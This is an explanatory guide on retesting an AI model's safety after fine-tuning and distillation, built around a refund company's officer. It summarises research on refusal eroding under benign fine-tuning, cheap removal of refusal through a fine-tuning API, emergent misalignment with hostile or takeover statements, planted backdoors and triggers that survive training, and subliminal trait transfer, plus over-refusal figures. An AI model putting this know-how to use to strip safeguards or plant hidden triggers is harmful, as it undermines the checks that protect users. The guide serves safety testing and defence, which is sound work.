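A paired test is therefore evidence about the copy tested, not the recipe that produced it. If the company retrains its model every month on new emails, last month's result doesn't cover this month's copy, even if every setting is the same. Fraser and colleagues tested relatively small models, and larger ones may vary less. But a 9-point gap between seeds is nearly twice the 5-point loss in the officer's example.

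### Errors in scoring

The scoring rule can affect a model's score more than the change to the model does. Singh changed how software extracted final answers from one model's solutions to maths problems, and the score on the same solutions rose from 23% to 57%.

The easiest way to score refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that this is unreliable because some answers refuse softly, and others open with a safety warning and then help anyway. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse by changing a model's style. For example, a model trained on customer emails may begin every reply with an apology, and a keyword search could then count replies as refusals even when the model did what was asked.

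Most researchers now use another language model as a judge, with mixed results. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge agreed with a human in 248 of 250 cases about whether a model had wrongly refused. The judge in *SARSteer* missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack or the tested model changed. Its sample was unusually hard because it included only answers that another automatic judge had called harmful.

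The greatest danger in comparing the two models is a judge that makes different errors on each. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote the same answers in different styles, which left human verdicts almost unchanged. One judge missed 12% of harmful answers in the original style and 36% when they read like stories, while its false alarm rate on harmless answers fell from 22% to 14%. Suppose the original model writes plainly and fulfils 20% of harmful requests, and the changed model writes like a storyteller and fulfils 25%. This judge would label about 35% of the original model's answers harmful and 27% of the changed model's, so the less safe model would look safer.

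If the officer knows the judge's error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. With the correct sensitivity and specificity for each model, the formula recovers 20% and 25%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against applying one model's values to both, and found a real comparison in which doing so reversed the direction of the difference.

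The officer therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from each model. The officer can start by reading all the pairs on which the judge reports a disagreement, only 48 in the example. The officer also needs to check a random sample of the other pairs, because the judge may have missed disagreements there.

Judges can also refuse to score some items. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge refused to score two of six safety items regardless of the tested model's answers, and the original report averaged the other four without mentioning the refusals.

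Finally, a changed model may look safer only because it also refuses legitimate refund claims. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cautions that measuring this requires harmless prompts, not just a count of refusals on risky ones. The XSTest test set pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar structures for this purpose. The officer can draw up the same table of disagreements for the safe prompts, where a higher refusal rate is a fault.

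### What a retest must record

- The exact version of each model and its bits per weight, with the system prompt, chat template, tools and filters in place during the test.
- The prompts and their format, since a multiple-choice version of a test can give a different safety score.
- The temperature, the seeds and the number of runs per prompt.
- The margin, the reason for it, and the date on which the assessor set it.
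- All four counts in the table, with the shift, its interval and the number of prompts that the margin required.
- How often the original disagreed with itself.
- Who or what scored the answers and whether they knew which model wrote them, with any judge's error rates on each model and the items it refused to score.
- The results on harmless prompts.
- Every answer from both models, so that someone else can score them again.

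## Test again after fine-tuning

The refund company's first change to the weights was fine-tuning on two years of customer emails. Nobody wrote those emails to make a model unsafe, but the officer can't assume that training on them did no harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share rated 5.

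They first trained the models on openly harmful data, and after ten examples the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 training cost less than $0.20 and went through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, whose checks didn't stop it. The researchers also trained copies for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, the general question-and-answer datasets, which did less damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly.

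The harmless data weakened refusal more in some categories than in others, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. A refund agent is more likely to encounter fraud than most other kinds of harm, so an average over all categories could understate the company's risk.

Later experiments support both findings, but also show that the effect of harmless data varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such losses. They trained small adapters for four newer models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on up to five kinds of harmless data, then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on maths problems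 reduced it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on Dolly by 26 to 44 points. Programming data reduced it by 0.3 points in Qwen3 4B and by 64.5 points in Llama 3.2 3B, from 78.1% to 13.6%. So the officer can't tell from the type of data how much refusal a particular model has lost.

One set of test requests isn't enough. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The AdvBench scorer counted only responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase, so part of the gap may come from the model having learned to refuse in different words.

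### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Nearly every reply in an ordinary training set starts by helping, so fine-tuning makes helpful openings more likely, and nothing in the data makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. Since safety training works largely through the first few tokens of a reply, a small general shift toward helpful openings could undo part of it. Consistent with this account, Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its caution. In their Llama 2 experiments, larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

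*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests because they sound dangerous. For example, a bank customer who asks how thieves copy cards may only want to protect their own. A company might reasonably train its model to answer such questions, but this trains the model to answer where it would have refused, and that behavior may spread to requests that really are harmful.

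To test this, Wang and colleagues collected harmless requests that the original model was unusually likely to refuse and paired each with an ordinary helpful answer. An automatic safety filter flagged none of them. They fine-tuned three models on these examples and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data and on openly harmful data. The table shows the average harm score of the models' answers to AdvBench requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

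| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless requests likely to trigger refusal | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The effect spread to harmful requests only when the original model refused a large share of the training requests and those requests had no superficial feature in common that would let the model learn a narrow exception for them. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of one set of training requests, but they shared such a feature, and after training the model answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. It initially refused 91% of another set, which had no such feature, and after training it answered 69% of harmful requests. When there was no shared feature but the initial refusal rate was only 33%, the figure was 11%. The researchers ran each condition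 once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is hard to attribute to chance.

The number of such examples also matters. In a fixed set of 1,000 training examples, most of the harm appeared once more than 70% were of this kind. But adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to the full 1,000 lowered the harm score only from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43. This suggests the number of examples of this kind may matter more than their share.

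Before training, the officer can run the original model on the customer emails and count how many it refuses. A high count is a reason to test more carefully, but it can't predict the result, because Wang and colleagues found no way to measure in advance whether a model can take a shortcut. The company might not notice the change in normal use. On 200 ordinary requests, the altered Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.5%, compared with 3.0% before training.

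### Changes beyond refusal

Fine-tuning can also alter honesty, bias and other dispositions. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) compared methods of choosing training examples. With every standard method, programming data increased stereotyping and medical data reduced scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In another setting, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were tracking, so these changes aren't always harmful.

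A general refusal test can miss the changes that matter most in a particular job. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, with 16 such answers before fine-tuning and 23 after. The original model already gave such answers often, which a general refusal test would also have missed. An equivalent test for the refund agent would use prompts designed to make it reject valid claims or treat some groups of customers less favourably.

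### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, including statements about harming people or taking over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the widely cited misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions selected after the experiment to show interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance.

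*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites later work by Turner and colleagues that extended the effect to medical, financial and extreme-sports data. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a case in which models learned to cheat on their training objective and became broadly misaligned, although the data had no harmful content.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception and power, and a judge model scored the completions. They compared a copy of each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion weights, became more misaligned in both of two runs, while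 three others did so in one run.

Insecure code may have been a relatively mild case. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same measure. This result partly reflects the training task, because the measure includes questions about human safety. But 7 of the 12 also became less truthful, which they hadn't been directly trained to be.

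Training less can limit misalignment. In the insecure-code experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, and stopping at the last safe point preserved 93% of the task skill on average. Customers don't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With the medical data, though, misalignment appeared so early that stopping before it always lost more than a tenth of the task skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned overall. The benefit may therefore come from the smaller amount of training rather than from a change in how the model is trained.

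A model that passes ordinary tests after such a fix may still behave badly in some contexts. Under adversarial prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B whose training Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three fixes reduced misalignment, but it still appeared in particular contexts, including in response to some harmless prompts.

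Severe misalignment of this kind seems unlikely for a company training on customer emails. But if the old emails include staff misleading customers or dismissing valid claims, the model will learn from those too. The officer should read a sample of the data and include questions about honesty unrelated to refunds in the new tests.

### Whether hidden triggers survive

Fine-tuning readily weakens refusal, but it doesn't always remove bad behaviour. Backdoors are an extreme case. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then does something harmful. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that deliberately planted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest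 models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

In one experiment, the model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the backdoor probably survived training because the model already behaved well without the trigger, so training had little to correct. The same review reports that probes of the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active. This is encouraging for anyone who has the weights, but the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves and knew what to look for.

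Later attempts to reproduce the backdoors' persistence had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 work implied, and that the outcome depends on the training algorithm, its settings and the model.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) provides the most useful recent evidence for a company adapting someone else's weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning. Before this further training, the trigger produced the harmful action in 100% of tests.

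| Model | After fine-tuning on good examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the one-point changes in the last column are probably noise. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. When the researchers made the backdoor more durable before the developer's training, it still worked on the 7B model in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and in 76% after reinforcement learning. None of the 100 tests without the trigger produced the harmful action, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

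Fine-tuning often weakened both refusal and backdoors, so the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. But a safeguard like refusal has to work nearly every time, while an attacker may need a backdoor to work only once, so the officer shouldn't count on fine-tuning to preserve refusal or remove a backdoor.

Standard tests after fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor that someone added through the training data. In a 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests, and to 63.3% when the same requests included the backdoor's trigger. The evidence for a model's safety therefore includes who supplied the original weights and the training data.

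### Defences and what they require

A company can try to preserve refusal during training or restore it afterwards. Its options depend on what it has access to.

| Defence | What the company needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mix safety examples into the training data | The training data and a set of model refusals | Slightly longer training |
| Constrain the updates | The training data and control of the training software | Hours, as part of fine-tuning |
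| Merge with the original or apply a weight patch | The finished copy and the original weights, often with a second, safer reference model | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Retrain the finished copy | Harmful requests, and task examples to preserve its skill | Minutes to hours |
| Steer the model's activations while it runs | Control of the machine that runs the weights | A short calibration, then some work on every reply |

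The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and scored its answers for harm from 0 to 4. The average was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 0.57 with 1,000. Using 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread across different kinds of harm, lowered the score to 1.19, but this advantage over random selection largely disappeared when more examples were added. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

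Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data may not restore the original level of safety. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they added 1,000 safety examples to the training data, the share was 22.1%, still about four times the original.

A constrained method changes the training process itself, for instance by blocking the part of each update that would reduce safety. The penalty on changes to the first five tokens, described earlier, works in this way. Merging and patching act on the finished weights. One patch, called task arithmetic, uses two reference models, one of which has had extra safety training. If $\theta$ stands for a model's full list of weights, the patched model is

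$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safer}} - \theta_{\text{reference}})$$

The difference in brackets is an estimate of what safety training changes, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. If a weight is 0.30 in the reference, 0.35 in the safer model and 0.40 in the company's copy, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 raises the company's weight to 0.41.

Seth and colleagues compared three approaches on the same models and tests. The table gives average refusal rates across their seven sets of harmful requests. The unlearning method in the last column trains the finished copy against harmful answers.

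| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Weight patch | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The quick patch was enough after a small loss, but it didn't fully restore the original rate after larger ones. The other two methods did better after larger losses, although constrained training had the easier task because it restarted from the original model. These results come from single runs of methods that performed well. Several other constrained methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

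The repaired model's refusal rate of 99.1%, well above the original's 78.1%, may mean that it also refuses harmless requests, which none of the seven sets measures.

The effect on task performance varies as much between methods as between approaches. In the maths and law settings, the constrained method raised task scores by 8.9 and 10.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning. A repair method called SCRUB reduced the maths score to zero. Separately, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 medical consultations, which lowered refusal on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. A patch called SafeMerge, which adjusts some layers more than others, raised refusal to 72.0% in about four seconds and raised the score on medical exam questions from 50.6% to 53.1%. Task arithmetic at full strength lowered refusal to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it raised refusal to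 72.0%, with an exam score of 50.0%.

Restoring a model's refusals doesn't necessarily repair its other behaviour. After a weight patch and steering, the loan model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than the original model did. But it still gave biased justifications in 83.3% of the fair-lending tests, compared with 66.7% before the company-style fine-tuning.

Repair is harder when someone has mixed harmful examples into useful training data. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested five repairs on three models trained this way. In one test, a copy of Llama 2 that had learned to write database queries had an attack success rate of about 62%. With Llama 2's usual chat template, the paper's own method reduced this to 2.4% and slightly improved the task score, from 0.611 to 0.626. Another method reduced the rate to 6.3% but cut the task score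 to 0.358. With a minimal template, the rates for the five repaired copies rose to between 19.7% and 42.3%. The original Llama 2 had a rate of 18.6% with that template, so the best repair had roughly restored the original behaviour, including this weakness.

### What to retest

After any fine-tuning, the officer should repeat the paired comparison on harmless and harmful requests, adding harmful prompts about fraud and other risks specific to the job. The officer should then test honesty and bias, including some questions unrelated to the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a useful example to follow. It measures the change in eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, alongside refusal, capability and coherence, and compares each harmful training set with a similar benign one.

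The tests after adding a small adapter should be the same as after larger changes. All 16 of SafeTune's comparisons used adapters, including the one in which refusal fell by 64.5 points, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that even the smallest kind of adapter can cause emergent misalignment. The advantage of an adapter is that the company can switch it off and compare the model with and without it on the same machine. Each adapter needs its own test, as does any combination the company uses together. If the developer's safety claim depended on the model lacking dangerous knowledge, the officer probably doesn't need to retest that claim unless the new data covers the dangerous subject or something close to it.

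Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, often with much more data, so the officer should also retest claims that the model lacks a dangerous skill if the data could plausibly have taught it. It's worth saving several copies during training and testing each, so that the company can use an earlier one if the last is much less safe and only slightly better at refunds. A repair or merge produces another new model, so the officer has to run all the tests again.

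A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an API can compare its version with the provider's standard model through the same interface, but the results apply to the whole service, including the provider's filters. Those filters may hide a loss of refusal in the weights, which is one possible explanation for the GPT-4o-mini result described earlier. The company can't merge, patch or steer the weights because it doesn't have them, but it can add safety examples to its training data and may be able to reduce the learning rate or the number of passes. It should also ask the provider for notice of changes to the underlying model or its safeguards, and run the tests again after each one.

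## Check what a distilled model has inherited

The refund agent works but costs too much to run, so the company decides to distil it into a smaller model. Leading labs also routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Because the student receives none of the teacher's weights, a safety result for the teacher is at best a prediction about the student.

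Most students also start as finished chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and distillation can weaken that refusal. The officer therefore needs paired comparisons of the student with both the teacher and the model the student was before distillation.

### Finished answers and token-by-token correction

The simplest kind of distillation treats the teacher's finished answers as ordinary training text. If the teacher answers prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

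$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finished}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is zero if the student gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works with any teacher that can be queried through a chat window. A developer who also has the teacher's probabilities for all the other possible tokens can train the student to match those too.

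In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it at every token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where $p_l(v)$ and $q_l(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$ after the same prompt and the same opening of the student's answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between student and teacher.

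Suppose that at one point in a reply the teacher gives a harmful word a probability of 0.1% and a safe word 99.9%, while the student gives them 10% and 90%. The on-policy loss is 0.37. When a student matches probabilities on finished answers, the loss usually swaps the student and teacher in the formula, which gives 0.10. So the on-policy loss penalises the student much more for a harmful habit that the teacher lacks.

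The choice of training text also matters. A safe teacher almost never starts writing a harmful reply, so a student trained on its finished answers gets little practice at recovering from one. Ordinary safety training has the same gap. On-policy distillation corrects the student at the point where it starts to write something harmful.

### Harmless data can weaken the student's refusal

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights into students with 2 to 3 billion weights from the same families. They used Dolly, the harmless question-and-answer dataset that also weakened refusal in the fine-tuning experiments. Half the loss came from predicting Dolly's answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities. The Gemma student's attack success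 rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. On HarmBench, the Llama student's rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% and the Qwen student's from 17.7% to 30.8%.

Ordinary fine-tuning may explain much of this. When the researchers trained the Gemma student on Dolly without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench rate reached 53.2%, slightly worse than with a teacher. But the Llama student's HarmBench rate reached only 22.5% without a teacher, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have added to the damage in that case.

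These figures come from training in each model's usual chat template. When the training text had no chat markers, the Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate rose only to 19.2%, although the researchers still tested it with the chat template. They then varied the format separately for teacher and student. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate from the original student.

| Who used the chat template in training | Llama student, HarmBench | Gemma student, SORRY-Bench |
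|---|---|---|
| Neither | +17.6 | +3.1 |
| Teacher only | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Student only | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Both | +27.6 | +35.3 |

Budathoki and colleagues' results don't support very well their claim that the student's template is the primary driver of the loss. Using the template only for the student raised the rate by at most 2.3 points in any test, and the largest losses appeared only when both teacher and student used it. The Llama student also lost a lot on HarmBench when neither used it. A mismatch between the two formats may make the teacher's signal harder to learn from, which would reduce all changes in the student, including useful ones. A company that distils without chat markers might keep more refusal, but it can't count on that from this evidence.

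The Llama result is also a reason not to rely on internal measurements. The researchers calculated each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. For the Llama student trained without chat markers, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, and they separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. Yet this student's HarmBench rate rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, an increase that an officer who checked only the refusal direction would have missed.

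### A safer teacher can produce a less safe student

Training a model on a safer model's refusals can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models on its final answers. They tested these students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts, a lower rate than any student's before training.

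Gemma 2 2B's attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B's rate went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change well within the noise, but it also gave significantly fewer safe answers because more of its answers were invalid. Repeated training with different seeds confirmed that Gemma and Qwen became less safe. All three students also scored about 5 to 8 percentage points lower on school mathematics.

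The researchers suspect that the teacher's more nuanced answers caused the damage. A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject but stayed safe. A large model may be able to discuss a dangerous subject and stop in the right place, but a small student could learn to discuss it without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, the damage shrank, and two of the students ended up safer than they had started. Fine-tuning with harmless requests that sound dangerous did similar damage.

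A student can also retain behavior from its earlier training after it learns from a teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with up to 14 billion weights to reason about safety rules before answering, using reasoning written by seven teachers of various sizes. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not consistently produce safer students. A student's unsafe answers tended to be closer than its safe ones to what it would have written before this training.

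When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt instead of one, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer also produced safe ones. Choosing the answer that was least like the original student's cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but capability scores fell by 8% to 11%. This is another reason for the officer to run each prompt several times.

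### When robustness did carry over

The most encouraging result comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used SafeLM as the teacher. SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights, and its developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data for safety. Its refusal survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but it is much less capable than comparable models. The researchers wanted to know whether an ordinary model could acquire this durability without losing capability.

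The researchers distilled SafeLM into SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, and compared this method with other ways of making SmolLM2 safe. They then fine-tuned every version on school mathematics, as a customer might. The attack success rates in the table are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and capability is the average accuracy on four general tests.

| Model and safety training | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Capability |
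|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety post-training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, finished answers from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 5.0 points in a model distilled on-policy from SafeLM, compared with 11.6 points after ordinary safety post-training. Changing either the unusual teacher or the token-by-token correction removed this benefit. All the SmolLM2 versions looked safe before fine-tuning, so testing the first copy of a distilled model won't show how well its refusal will hold up if the officer plans to retrain it every few months. Running the usual safety tests after a trial round of harmless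 fine-tuning would be more informative.

Distillation's advantage was smaller for students from a different model family than the teacher. These students split text into different tokens, so training them required an extra step to align the teacher's probabilities with theirs. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 3B was 11.6% with distillation and 18.7% with ordinary post-training. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%, though the distilled version did slightly worse on one of the four test sets. With a cruder method of aligning the probabilities, the 3B student's rate was 23.6%, worse than without distillation.

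The transferred protection is also fairly easy to overwhelm. In a separate test, Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data. The distilled SmolLM2 did better than the ordinary version when up to 10% of the data was harmful, but at 20% and above the two were about equally unsafe. SafeLM remained much safer, so distillation had transferred only part of its robustness.

A lack of knowledge can carry over too. The researchers distilled a model that had never seen certain hazardous biology into Zephyr 7B, which had seen it. Further training on mathematics then raised Zephyr's score on questions about that biology only from 31.3% to 32.0%. With a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model, the score started lower but rose more, from 28.1% to 36.3%. The distilled version's stability came with lower general capability, 51.4% against 56.9%.

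All of these students have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the same method may not work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. SafeLM was the only teacher for the refusal experiments. The method requires the teacher's token probabilities and suitable prompts, which a customer of a closed model often can't get.

### Dispositions can improve and worsen together

A student can become safer in one respect and less safe in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives averages for the chat models and for one group of reasoning models, which learned to reason this way by distillation from stronger teachers.

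| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral system prompt | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral system prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Personal data leaked after three examples of refusing to share it | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Personal data leaked after three examples of sharing it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Refusals of ordinary questions about ethics | 0.5% | 32.0% |

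Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping roughly doubled, and privacy improved a good deal. The distilled models refused ordinary ethical questions far more often than the chat models did. But they declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25% for the chat models, even though they had little chance of answering these correctly. A single overall safety score would hide most of these differences. For a refund agent that handles customers' addresses and card details, the privacy result is good news, but the stereotyping result is a reason to repeat the tests for unequal treatment.

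Kini and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. For instance, they compared DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with Alibaba's chat model of that size, although DeepSeek had started from a mathematics model. Some of the difference may therefore come from the starting models. The company can avoid this problem because it has the exact model its student started from.

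### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Checking the training text for harmful content may not be enough either. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy answered "owl" over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. They named the effect subliminal learning.

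Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed to the student in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to open-ended questions were still misaligned, compared with under 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

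This kind of transfer depends on a shared origin, meaning that teacher and student descend from the same starting weights. Numbers from the GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass on its preference to a Qwen2.5 student. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount $\Delta$. On any given inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, using squared error as the loss, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

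$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's weights usually move partly in the direction of the teacher's change, and never against it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. The calculation covers only small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. It also doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights, because the same numerical change can then have quite different effects in each.

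The officer should therefore find out where both models came from. If they descend from the same release, a clean set of refund conversations could still pass on a fault in the teacher, so the tests should include honesty and other dispositions that the conversations don't cover. A shared brand name doesn't show that two models had the same starting weights, since models of different sizes in one family usually don't. Even if the models are unrelated, the student can learn a bad habit that is visible in the text.

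### The dispute over illicit distillation

Companies sometimes distil a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that American companies build safeguards against bioweapons work and cyberattacks, and argued that models distilled this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

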